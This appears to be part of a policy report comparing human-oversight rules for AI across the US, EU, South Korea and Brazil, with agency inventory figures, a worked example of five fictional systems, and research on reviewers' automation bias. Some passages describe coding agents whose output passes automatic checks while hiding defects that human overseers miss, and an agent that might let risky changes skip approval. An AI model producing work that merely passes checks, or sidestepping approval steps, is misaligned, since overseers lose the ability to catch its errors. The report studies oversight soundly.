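The override rate needs a comparison. Suppose recruiters at the firm overrule the software in 2 of 200 cases. The auditor asks two experienced recruiters to assess the same 200 applications without seeing the scores, and they agree with each other but disagree with the software on 30. The firm's recruiters are then probably following the software. If the two recruiters disagree with it on only three, the low override rate is much less worrying. (The auditor should use fictional applications for planted errors, so that the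 test doesn't cost a real applicant a job.)

An auditor can assess reviewers' authority partly by interviewing them and partly by examining the firm's targets. A recruiter has a strong reason to approve if every override, but no approval, must be explained to a director, or if the firm pays bonuses for speed.

Kupor supports the check on recorded reasons and wants the file to include the official's independent conclusion, citing specific application material. An operator that relies on human review should therefore keep logs from the first day, because it can't reliably reconstruct reading times or reasons a year later.

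### How many systems the tests catch

US federal agencies publish the most detailed figures. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a total of 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, of which agencies classed 445, or about 12%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses for 2024, or 16.5% of the inventory. Martorana's *AI in Action* (2025) gave an earlier figure of about 13%, from an inventory of just over 1,700 uses. The difference probably comes from the larger total that Brookings used. The larger total also explains why Government Executive reports that the inventory grew by 105% in 2025, while Brookings reports 69%.

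The share of uses that agencies placed in the riskier class fell between 2024 and 2025, although the number of uses in that class rose by 94. Part of the fall came from a change in what NASA reported, not from a change in risk. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research and development, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

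The new test also had some effect. Among the more than 1,000 uses that Brookings could match across the two years, agencies kept 175 riskier uses in the new class, moved 32 out and moved eight in. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

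Agencies also reported 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided were not, according to FedScoop. They excluded about one use in this way for every four they accepted as high-impact.

The EU has only older estimates of this kind. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it assumed in its impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 systems used in business functions and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the share would be 58%. Both estimates predate the final Act, including the four conditions in Article 6(3), and the 2026 changes.

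| Estimate | What it counts | Who classified it | Share in the riskier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | Uses by federal agencies, mostly civilian | The agencies | 12.3% |
| US, 2024 | The same, under the older test | The agencies | 16.5% |
| European Commission, 2021 | AI applications expected to fall under the proposal | The Commission, as an assumption | 5% to 15% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems in business functions | Researchers | 18%, with another 40% unclear |

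The US and EU figures aren't comparable, even though 12% is between 5% and 15%, because the tests and the things counted are different. A US "use case" is a particular scenario, so one program can appear several times. A sample of business software also contains no border checks or prison risk scores, and a government inventory contains few tools for pricing life insurance.

The US share also depends on which uses OMB tells agencies to count. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or sorting email, unless a particular use is high-impact. Listing each office's use separately would make the total much larger and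 the high-impact share much smaller without affecting anyone's safety.

The total is also not a count of running systems, because it includes planned, pilot and retired uses. Planned uses and pilots make up nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known, and retired uses make up about 9% of the inventory.

### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, federal agencies had to document that their high-impact AI uses followed M-25-21's minimum practices, or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, of the 28 agencies it contacted, some complied, some stopped using systems or reclassified them as not high-impact, and some published no update.

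The Department of Labor reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from data. Veterans Affairs completed the risk management fields for 90 deployed uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also reclassified four deployed uses as pre-deployment or retired, which exempted them from the requirements.

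Other agencies' statements were harder to reconcile with their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed an independent review as incomplete and monitoring as still under development. The State Department said it hadn't decommissioned anything, but its inventory listed a former high-impact pilot as retired. The inventory also gave no information about an appeals process for the department's two other high-impact uses.

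The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither published updated inventories nor responded to FedScoop. This matters because some of them use AI in sensitive work, such as Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify app, which lets agents photograph people and check their identity by biometric matching. Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that, before the deadline, the FBI, part of the Justice Department, hadn't completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact law enforcement uses.

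When Veterans Affairs moved four tools back to pre-deployment, it may have been following policy rather than evading it, because OMB had told agencies to stop using AI that didn't comply. That depends on whether staff actually stopped using the tools, which their inventory status can't prove. A change from deployed to pilot would deserve more suspicion, because a pilot can keep affecting people while exempt.

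Relabelling is also sometimes right. A general office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, so the Department of Energy may have corrected an overcautious label. But it changed the label in the month when the label began to carry obligations, and it didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment. A published explanation of how the laboratory's staff use the tools would settle most of the doubt.

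Agencies rarely used waivers, the formal way to exempt a system. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had already classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver. This suggests that even agencies that try to document their choices can find the categories confusing.

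Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk measures. This isn't directly comparable with Martorana's figure for December 2024, when agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their riskier uses, because that figure covers only impact assessments. An inventory entry for a deployed high-impact use has nine risk management fields. If agencies filled in each field for 80% of uses, and the gaps were unrelated, about 87% of uses would be missing at least one field.

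Missing information doesn't prove that an agency lacks a safeguard, since it may have trained its staff, for example, without reporting it. Brookings published its analysis on 15 April, so it may not reflect every update that agencies made around the deadline. Even so, agencies had a year to prepare, and many of the practices resembled those that OMB had first required in March 2024.

### What self-classification can and can't show

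In all these regimes, the organisation that would bear the duty is normally the first to decide whether the duty applies. Its answer is most reliable when it goes against its own interest. An agency that accepts that a system is high-impact takes on extra work, so it is probably right that the system matters. The 445 uses are therefore reasonable evidence of the minimum number of high-impact uses, apart from a few overcautious labels.

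The public learns much less about the other 3,166 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, but classed very few as high-impact, which is surprising for a department whose work includes public health. It may use AI mostly for paperwork, or it may interpret "principal basis" more narrowly than Veterans Affairs does. The inventory doesn't show which, because OMB requires the risk management fields only for deployed uses that the agency itself has classed as high-impact. If an agency wrongly classes a high-impact system as not high-impact, the system avoids both the safeguards and the reporting that might expose the mistake.

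The EU's database will have a similar gap. It will list systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), but a provider that decides its system doesn't match any use in Annex III doesn't have to register it under that rule, so the public won't see the decision. In South Korea, businesses must document their assessments but have to publish details only of systems they accept as high-impact.

Changes over time are more informative than totals. If an agency removes a label just before a deadline, or calls a tool decisive in its budget request but minor in its inventory, an auditor has a specific claim to investigate. Comparisons between agencies are weaker evidence because agencies do different work and interpret the test differently.

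An independent check of the systems outside the class would give a much better estimate of what self-classification misses. If auditors randomly sampled 100 of the 3,166 uses and found five that should have been high-impact, that would imply roughly 160 missed systems across the government. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 360. Auditors with less time could start with the 110 uses that agencies specifically excluded from the class. M-25-21 requires a written determination for each, so auditors should already have a justification to compare with what staff actually do.

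## Worked example: five systems under six instruments

An organisation that classifies its own system may reach a different result under each of the six instruments. The five systems below are fictional, and the organisations using them are all private. For comparison, each organisation operates in the US, the EU, South Korea and Brazil.

- A software company trained the loan model on past loans to score people who apply for home-improvement loans, and a bank uses it. A loan officer signs every decision but departs from the model's recommendation in only about one case in a hundred.
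- A software company built the ranking tool, and the recruitment firm uses it to sort applicants for its clients' vacancies. For each vacancy, a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest unread.
- A software company built the chatbot, and an online clothing shop uses it to answer questions about orders and returns. Nobody checks the answers before customers see them, but customers can ask for a member of staff.
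- A medical device company built the diagnostic aid, which marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a hospital uses it. A radiologist examines every scan and makes the diagnosis.
- An AI company built the software agent, and a furniture wholesaler uses it to rewrite its stock-control program and put the changes into operation. Engineers set the agent's goals and can stop it, but nobody approves each change.

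### The loan model in the United States

None of the three US instruments binds the bank, but it could choose to follow the first two.

Under the Blueprint, the bank's model is an automated system because it uses computation to aid a decision. It could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, because credit is one of the opportunities the Blueprint names. Personal finance is also on the Blueprint's list of sensitive fields. The bank should therefore give applicants a person to contact if they contest a refusal, and a cautious bank would have someone consider each refusal before it takes effect. The loan officer's signature may not count as human consideration if the officer signs without reading the application.

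The NIST framework covers the model because it covers all AI systems. The bank then decides how many wrong refusals it can tolerate and chooses its oversight accordingly.

The executive policies don't apply to the bank, because OMB's memo M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI. The memo would cover a federal agency that used the same model to decide applications for a federal loan programme. It lists that use as presumed to be high-impact, and an agency whose officers followed 99% of recommendations would struggle to argue that the model's output wasn't a principal basis for the decisions.

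### The loan model under the EU AI Act

| Question | Answer for the loan model | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it AI that the Act covers? | Yes, because it infers scores from patterns in past loans | Replacing it with a tool that only adds up points under human-written rules |
| 2. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? | No | Using it for social scoring |
| 3. Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? | No | Nothing realistic |
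| 4. Does Annex III list the use? | Yes, assessing people's creditworthiness | Limiting it to lending to companies, or to detecting fraud |
| 5. Does it meet a condition in Article 6(3)? | No, because it recommends a result in each case | Limiting it to a task such as sorting documents by type |
| 6. Does it profile people? | Yes, because it predicts whether they will repay | Removing the prediction, which is the purpose of the model |

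The model is therefore high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the software company must design it for oversight under Article 14, and the bank must appoint competent overseers under Article 26.

The fourth question is the most open to dispute. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls outside the credit-scoring entry if it only sets the price of credit, monitors the bank's existing loans, or values collateral. A system that assesses borrowers and sets their interest rates in one integrated process is still high-risk. The fraud exception applies only if the system's main purpose is detecting fraud.

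The draft also excludes premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans", because the Commission doesn't consider these services essential. A model that scores applicants for a €5,000 bathroom loan would be high-risk, but one that scores them for a €5,000 cruise might not be. The exclusion wouldn't help a bank that uses one model for both, because the provider has to show that it intends the system solely for non-essential services. The entry doesn't mention the purpose of a loan, and only its heading refers to essential services, so a court could disagree with the Commission. Relying on the draft is therefore risky for a lender that specialises in holiday loans.

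### The loan model in South Korea and Brazil

In South Korea, the bank must first determine its own status. It is probably an AI-using operator, because it uses the software company's model to provide loans. If it had built the model itself, it could try to argue that it provides only loans, not AI. Lending is clearly a covered area, since the CSET translation of Article 2(4) lists loan assessments.

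The remaining question is whether the model has a significant effect, which depends partly on whether an applicant can recover from a refusal. An applicant who wanted a new kitchen can probably wait, but one whose heating has failed may not be able to. The ministry's guidelines also give weight to substantive human review, which is hard to show when officers overrule 1% of recommendations. The model is probably high-impact, in which case the bank's duty to supervise it would already apply. The bank could ask the ministry to confirm this.

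Brazil's bill doesn't bind the bank because it isn't law. If Congress passed the Senate's text, it would be unclear whether the bank's system counted as high-risk. Credit scoring isn't on the high-risk list, but a regulator might treat bank credit as an essential private service. A loan for a new kitchen is harder to call essential than a basic bank account, so the bank would have a good case that the oversight duty and the right to human review don't apply.

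### What changes if the loan officer really decides

Suppose the bank changes its procedure. Each officer now reads the application, reaches a view, and only then looks at the score.

In South Korea, the model would probably stop being high-impact, and the bank's duty to supervise it would end. A federal agency that made the same change could probably remove the model from M-25-21's high-impact class too. In the EU, it would still be high-risk, because its maker still sells it to assess creditworthiness. The answers under the Blueprint, the NIST framework and Brazil's bill would also stay the same, although the bank would be much closer to the review the Blueprint recommends.

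The change would, however, affect Brazilian applicants' existing rights. Article 20 of the data protection law covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant could reasonably argue that a decision meets this test if an officer signed it without reading the file, but not if the officer made it independently.

### The other four systems

In the table, "covered" means that the instrument calls for human oversight of the system, or would if it were in force. The first column shows whether the instrument binds the organisation.

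| Instrument | Ranking tool | Shop chatbot | Diagnostic aid | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (binds nobody) | Covered: effect on employment | Uncertain: "meaningfully" has no definition | Covered: effect on healthcare | Not covered: no meaningful effect on people's rights or access |
| NIST framework (binds nobody) | Covered: any AI system | Covered: any AI system | Covered: any AI system | Covered: any AI system |
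| M-25-21 (binds federal agencies only) | Not covered, though federal hiring is on the presumed list | Not covered | Not covered, though diagnosis in a federal hospital is on the presumed list | Not covered |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties not yet in force) | Covered from December 2027: Annex III, point 4(a) | Not covered: no Annex III use | Covered from August 2028: Article 6(1) | Uncertain: depends on how its maker markets it |
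| South Korea's Act (binding now) | Covered: Article 2(4), decisions about individuals | Not covered: no listed area | Uncertain: depends on its class under device law | Not covered: no listed area |
| Brazil's bill (not yet law) | Covered: Article 14, recruitment | Not covered: no listed use | Uncertain: Article 14 requires a significant risk to health | Not covered: no listed use |

Of the five systems, the ranking tool is the one that the six instruments treat most consistently. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, other software that the recruitment firm might buy could be exempt in the EU, such as a program that schedules interviews or checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register. Annex III also doesn't cover a tool that job seekers use to rank vacancies for themselves. Two products with almost the same matching model could therefore differ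 in legal status. That seems right, because an applicant whom the firm's software ranks 400th can't ignore the result the way a job seeker can ignore a bad match.

The chatbot's status depends on what the shop uses it for. If the shop began to offer credit, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page indicates that the chatbot could explain the application form, and even tell customers how their answers might affect their chances, without becoming high-risk. It would be high-risk if it assessed whether they could repay. In South Korea, assessing repayment would bring it within the entry that covers loan assessments, and the shop would then have to consider how significant the effect was.

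The diagnostic aid's status in the EU depends mostly on whether medical device law requires a third party to assess it. MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical device authorities, lists Classes IIa, IIb and III as needing this assessment. Software that marks tumours should normally be in one of these classes.

The answer could be different if the hospital had built the software itself. A special exemption lets hospitals make devices for their own use, and MDCG lists these in-house devices as not needing the assessment, so they aren't high-risk by this route. This is odd for oversight, since no outside assessor would have examined the hospital's version. If the software also decided which emergency patients doctors saw first, it could still be high-risk under the Annex III entry on triage.

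According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the European Parliament wanted to move these AI requirements into product laws such as those for medical devices. The Council's position prevailed, so the AI Act and the device rules both apply. The association now sees the revision of the device rules as its main chance to change this, and the aid's maker should follow that revision before settling the design.

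Only the NIST framework clearly covers the software agent, even though nobody approves what it does. The other instruments look mainly at a system's field of use or its effect on people, and mistakes in a stock-control program mostly cost the wholesaler money. The wholesaler therefore has its own reasons to supervise the agent. But small changes to the facts could bring it within the EU Act:

- If its maker markets it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, it could be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.
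- If it also assigned leftover faults to engineers according to how quickly they had fixed earlier ones, it would closely resemble the Commission's example of a law firm's work-allocation system, which is high-risk.
- If the bank used it to make a substantial modification to the loan model, the bank could become the model's provider under Article 25 and have to meet Article 14's design requirements.

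The last of these is easy to miss because the engineers who set the agent's goals may not know that the program it changes is high-risk. A company that uses such agents should keep a list of the programs they may change and mark any that are high-risk.

### How many hours oversight takes

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that the bank receives 60,000 applications a year and refuses 30% of them, that the chatbot has two million conversations, and that the agent makes 10,000 changes. A full-time employee provides 1,600 hours of oversight a year.

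| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: review every application | 60,000 × 5 minutes | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Loans: review every refusal | 18,000 × 5 minutes | 1,500 | 0.9 |
| Loans: review a refusal if the applicant asks (10% do) | 1,800 × 20 minutes | 600 | 0.4 |
| Loans: system-level oversight | 1,200 sampled × 10 minutes, plus 5 hours of monitoring a week | 460 | 0.3 |
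| Chatbot: review every conversation | 2,000,000 × 1 minute | about 33,300 | 20.8 |
| Chatbot: system-level oversight | 5,000 sampled × 3 minutes, plus 5 hours of monitoring a week | 510 | 0.3 |
| Agent: approve every change | 10,000 × 15 minutes | 2,500 | 1.6 |
| Agent: approve only changes that are hard to undo (5%) | 500 × 15 minutes | 125 | 0.1 |

With system-level oversight, the bank's hours fall by about 91% and the shop's by more than 98%. The shop saves more because the sample it needs hardly depends on the number of conversations. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, a random sample of 5,000 will measure the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, whether there are two million conversations or twenty million. Reviewing every conversation would take ten times as long if the shop grew tenfold. (The system-level figures leave out the cost of keeping someone on call to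 stop the software.)

None of the six instruments requires the shop to spend 33,300 hours. Doing so would also be impractical, because customers start almost four conversations a minute, day and night, and each customer would have to wait for an employee.

The bank's choice is harder. Under Article 14 of the EU Act, 460 hours might be enough if that is proportionate to the risk. Reviewing every refusal comes closest to the Blueprint's advice, but it would miss people the model wrongly approves for loans they can't afford.

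In South Korea, the bank could probably avoid the supervision duty by having officers properly review every application. At five minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, more than ten times as long as system-level oversight. Five minutes may be too short for a substantive review, and 15 minutes each would take 15,000 hours. The exemption therefore makes financial sense mainly for a bank whose officers already read the files, unless the Act's other duties for high-impact AI are very expensive.

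A sample also does little for most of the people the model gets wrong. If 1% of the bank's decisions are mistaken, 600 applicants a year get the wrong answer, and a random sample of 1,200 decisions will find about 12 of them. The bank can help more of the 600 if the 12 mistakes have a common cause. For example, if most of the 12 are self-employed people whose income the model misreads, the bank can correct the model and reopen other self-employed applicants' cases. If the mistakes have no common cause, each of the other 588 applicants depends on somebody reviewing their case.

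The bank could combine sampling with review on request. This would take 1,060 hours, less than reviewing every refusal. It would work well for applicants who know that software scored them and are willing to complain. The others would get no individual review, so the bank should tell every refused applicant about the model and how to reach a person.

The wholesaler could require approval for only certain actions by the agent, as Jeong Jun-hwa suggested in Seoul. Approving the 5% of changes that are hard to undo takes 125 hours, but somebody has to identify them first. If the agent decides which changes need approval, it could mistakenly let one skip the check. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring an engineer to approve any change that deletes stock records.

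## Does required oversight work, and what does it cost?

The bank in the worked example could spend between 460 and 5,000 hours a year overseeing its loan model. This oversight protects applicants only if the people doing it notice and correct the model's errors. Most of the research is on case-by-case review, and much of it is discouraging.

### How an oversight rule can protect bad software

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen relied on the discretion of the official using the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

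Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges regularly overrode risk-assessment software, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explaining the output to people didn't solve the problem, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more.

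Green also argues that an oversight rule can make things worse. Suppose critics say an agency's algorithm is inaccurate, and the agency replies that an official makes every final decision. The criticism loses force, the agency adopts the algorithm, and the official misses its errors. The agency and the vendor can then blame the official. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

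This argument depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. The rule did harm if the agency would have had to fix or abandon the algorithm, but if it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer might have caught some errors. Green shows how agencies use oversight to defend their software, but doesn't measure how often they would have given it up without the rule.

The review also defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so it barely covers system-level oversight. Green's own proposal, "institutional oversight", would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human review works, and get public approval.

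In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued for using human overseers only where they have been proven to prevent harm. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that involved paying back money, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well in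 that task.

The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One worked without AI, one got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

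Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Biased software can shift a group's decisions even when the people overseeing it often disagree with it, so an auditor shouldn't treat a high override rate as proof that oversight prevents discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they needed more guidance on when to override the AI, and didn't say they were willing to challenge their employer's guidelines.

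People can follow biased advice much more closely than this. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people advised by a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the CV database, or skip the list. The score in the table is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, given the CVs available, so 1 means equal chances.

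| Who selected the candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and their own searches | 0.85 |

Two differences may explain why these recruiters reduced the AI's bias while the professionals in the experiment didn't. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the experiment showed gender and nationality. Jobindex's recruiters also searched for candidates themselves instead of only choosing between candidates they were given.

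The Jobindex figures have limits too. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the last two rows may cover different kinds of job. The data also show whom recruiters contacted, not whom employers hired.

### When a human decision improves accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

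The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice.

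This is awkward for oversight rules, since organisations often adopt software because it outperforms their staff. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so giving a human the final decision would probably lower average accuracy on more tasks now. But oversight has other aims besides average accuracy. A reviewer who makes slightly more small mistakes than the software may still be worthwhile if they prevent a few disastrous ones.

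Reviewers can also be too suspicious of AI. *What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with the general public on an identification task. One group followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice more often. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Training that only warns people against trusting AI could make that mistake more common.

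### New experiments with AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An overseer's assurance that the output looks fine is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

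Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, so the gap doesn't prove that giving reviewers more time would double their success.

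Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer's attention may fade quickly when a system appears to be working.

Better displays haven't solved this yet. The last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

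### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments can overstate how well reviewers would perform at work. Two thirds of the tasks in the coding experiment began with faulty code, but a deployed system might make one mistake in a hundred, which gives its reviewers much less reason to stay alert. Experiments are also usually short. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which had experts check an AI's grading without direct time pressure, notes that real oversight spans longer periods and repeated sessions, which may reveal further problems.

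Experiments can also make reviewers look worse than they are in practice. A loan officer can phone an applicant about a strange figure and may lose their job over a serious mistake, while most participants in experiments can't make such checks and don't risk their jobs. Experiments also rarely include an organisation's other safeguards. If a recruiter misses an error, the applicant may appeal, or a monthly audit may find a pattern of errors and lead the firm to correct the software.

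Together, the experiments are good evidence that rule-makers can't assume reviewers will catch errors, but much weaker evidence of how many errors reviewers at a particular bank or hospital will miss.

### Many cases, few errors and little time

Rare errors are hard to spot. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets when targets were less common. In one test, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgments didn't reduce the misses in that test, because most people made the same mistake.

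The EU's two-person check for face matches should stop more false matches than a majority vote, because both people must confirm the match. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both accept 36% of false matches, while a majority of three will accept about 65%. The benefit shrinks if the same lookalikes tend to fool all the reviewers.

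When errors are rare, reviewers can add more mistakes than they remove. The table illustrates this with 10,000 hypothetical outputs, assuming that a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong ones but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones.

| | If 1% of outputs are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 2,000 |
| Corrected by the reviewer | 80 | 1,600 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 495 | 400 |
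| Wrong after review | 515 | 800 |

With this reviewer, checking everything reduces the number of mistakes only if more than about 6% of outputs are wrong before review. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the bank's officers reviewed only refusals, for example, every wrong change would be a loan the bank shouldn't have made, and some of those borrowers would repay anyway.

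People review AI output less well under time pressure, particularly when disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

Some systems leave people too little time to react, which makes a stop control useless. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

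These findings support using case-by-case review more narrowly, mainly where errors are fairly common or very harmful and the reviewer has information the system lacks. They support a different kind of oversight elsewhere, rather than exempting all other systems. For example, a reviewer who compares a year of decisions can see that software rejects more women than men with similar qualifications, which no single application would reveal. The reviewer can also spend 20 minutes on each case in a small sample, and add cases that look suspicious.

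Some systems need more than periodic checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work, because some actions are damaging or irreversible. That supports having engineers approve the wholesaler's hard-to-undo changes, but it is a weak argument for having them watch every step, because attention seems to fade quickly.

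### Checking compliance: checklists and empirical tests

An authority that enforces an oversight duty has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and knows about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

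Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist covering who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers are adequately trained to recognise risks. A recruitment firm could do well on both points and still employ a recruiter who misses most of the software's mistakes.

Empirical tests measure the outcome the law is meant to achieve, but they take time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a firm should repeat them, for instance whether it should do so after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, using an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer.

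A basic test with planted errors needn't be expensive. At the recruitment firm, a recruiter would need about five hours to review 60 wrongly ranked fictional applications at five minutes each. If the recruiter caught 45 of them, the true detection rate would plausibly be between about 63% and 84%. The firm should spread the 60 among several thousand real applications, because a recruiter will probably catch a larger share of errors in a test where half the applications are wrong than at work, where errors are rarer.

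Fairness is harder to test because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an employer's overseer must follow the software provider's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed correct decision, an authority can't easily show that automation bias caused a wrong one. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias was the cause.

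### The European Commission's cost estimate

The figure that matters most here comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 per AI system. Its researchers arrived at this by adding up three amounts:

- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time
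- €500 for software
- €864 for 27 hours of staff time on hiring, software upgrades and training.

The researchers estimated that five requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy, would together cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the price of their €170,000 reference system. Oversight made up about 27% of that cost. They lowered the total to €18,629 after allowing for what companies would already be doing by 2025.

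The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know how many systems lacked adequate oversight, what oversight regulators would accept as meaningful, or whether providers would have to redesign their products. They also estimated the cost of a policy proposal, before the EU had settled the final wording of Article 14.

The estimate is plausible only for light system-level oversight. A tenth of a full-time job is about 160 hours a year. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, the bank's system-level arrangement would cost about €14,700 a year, and reviewing every application would cost €160,000.

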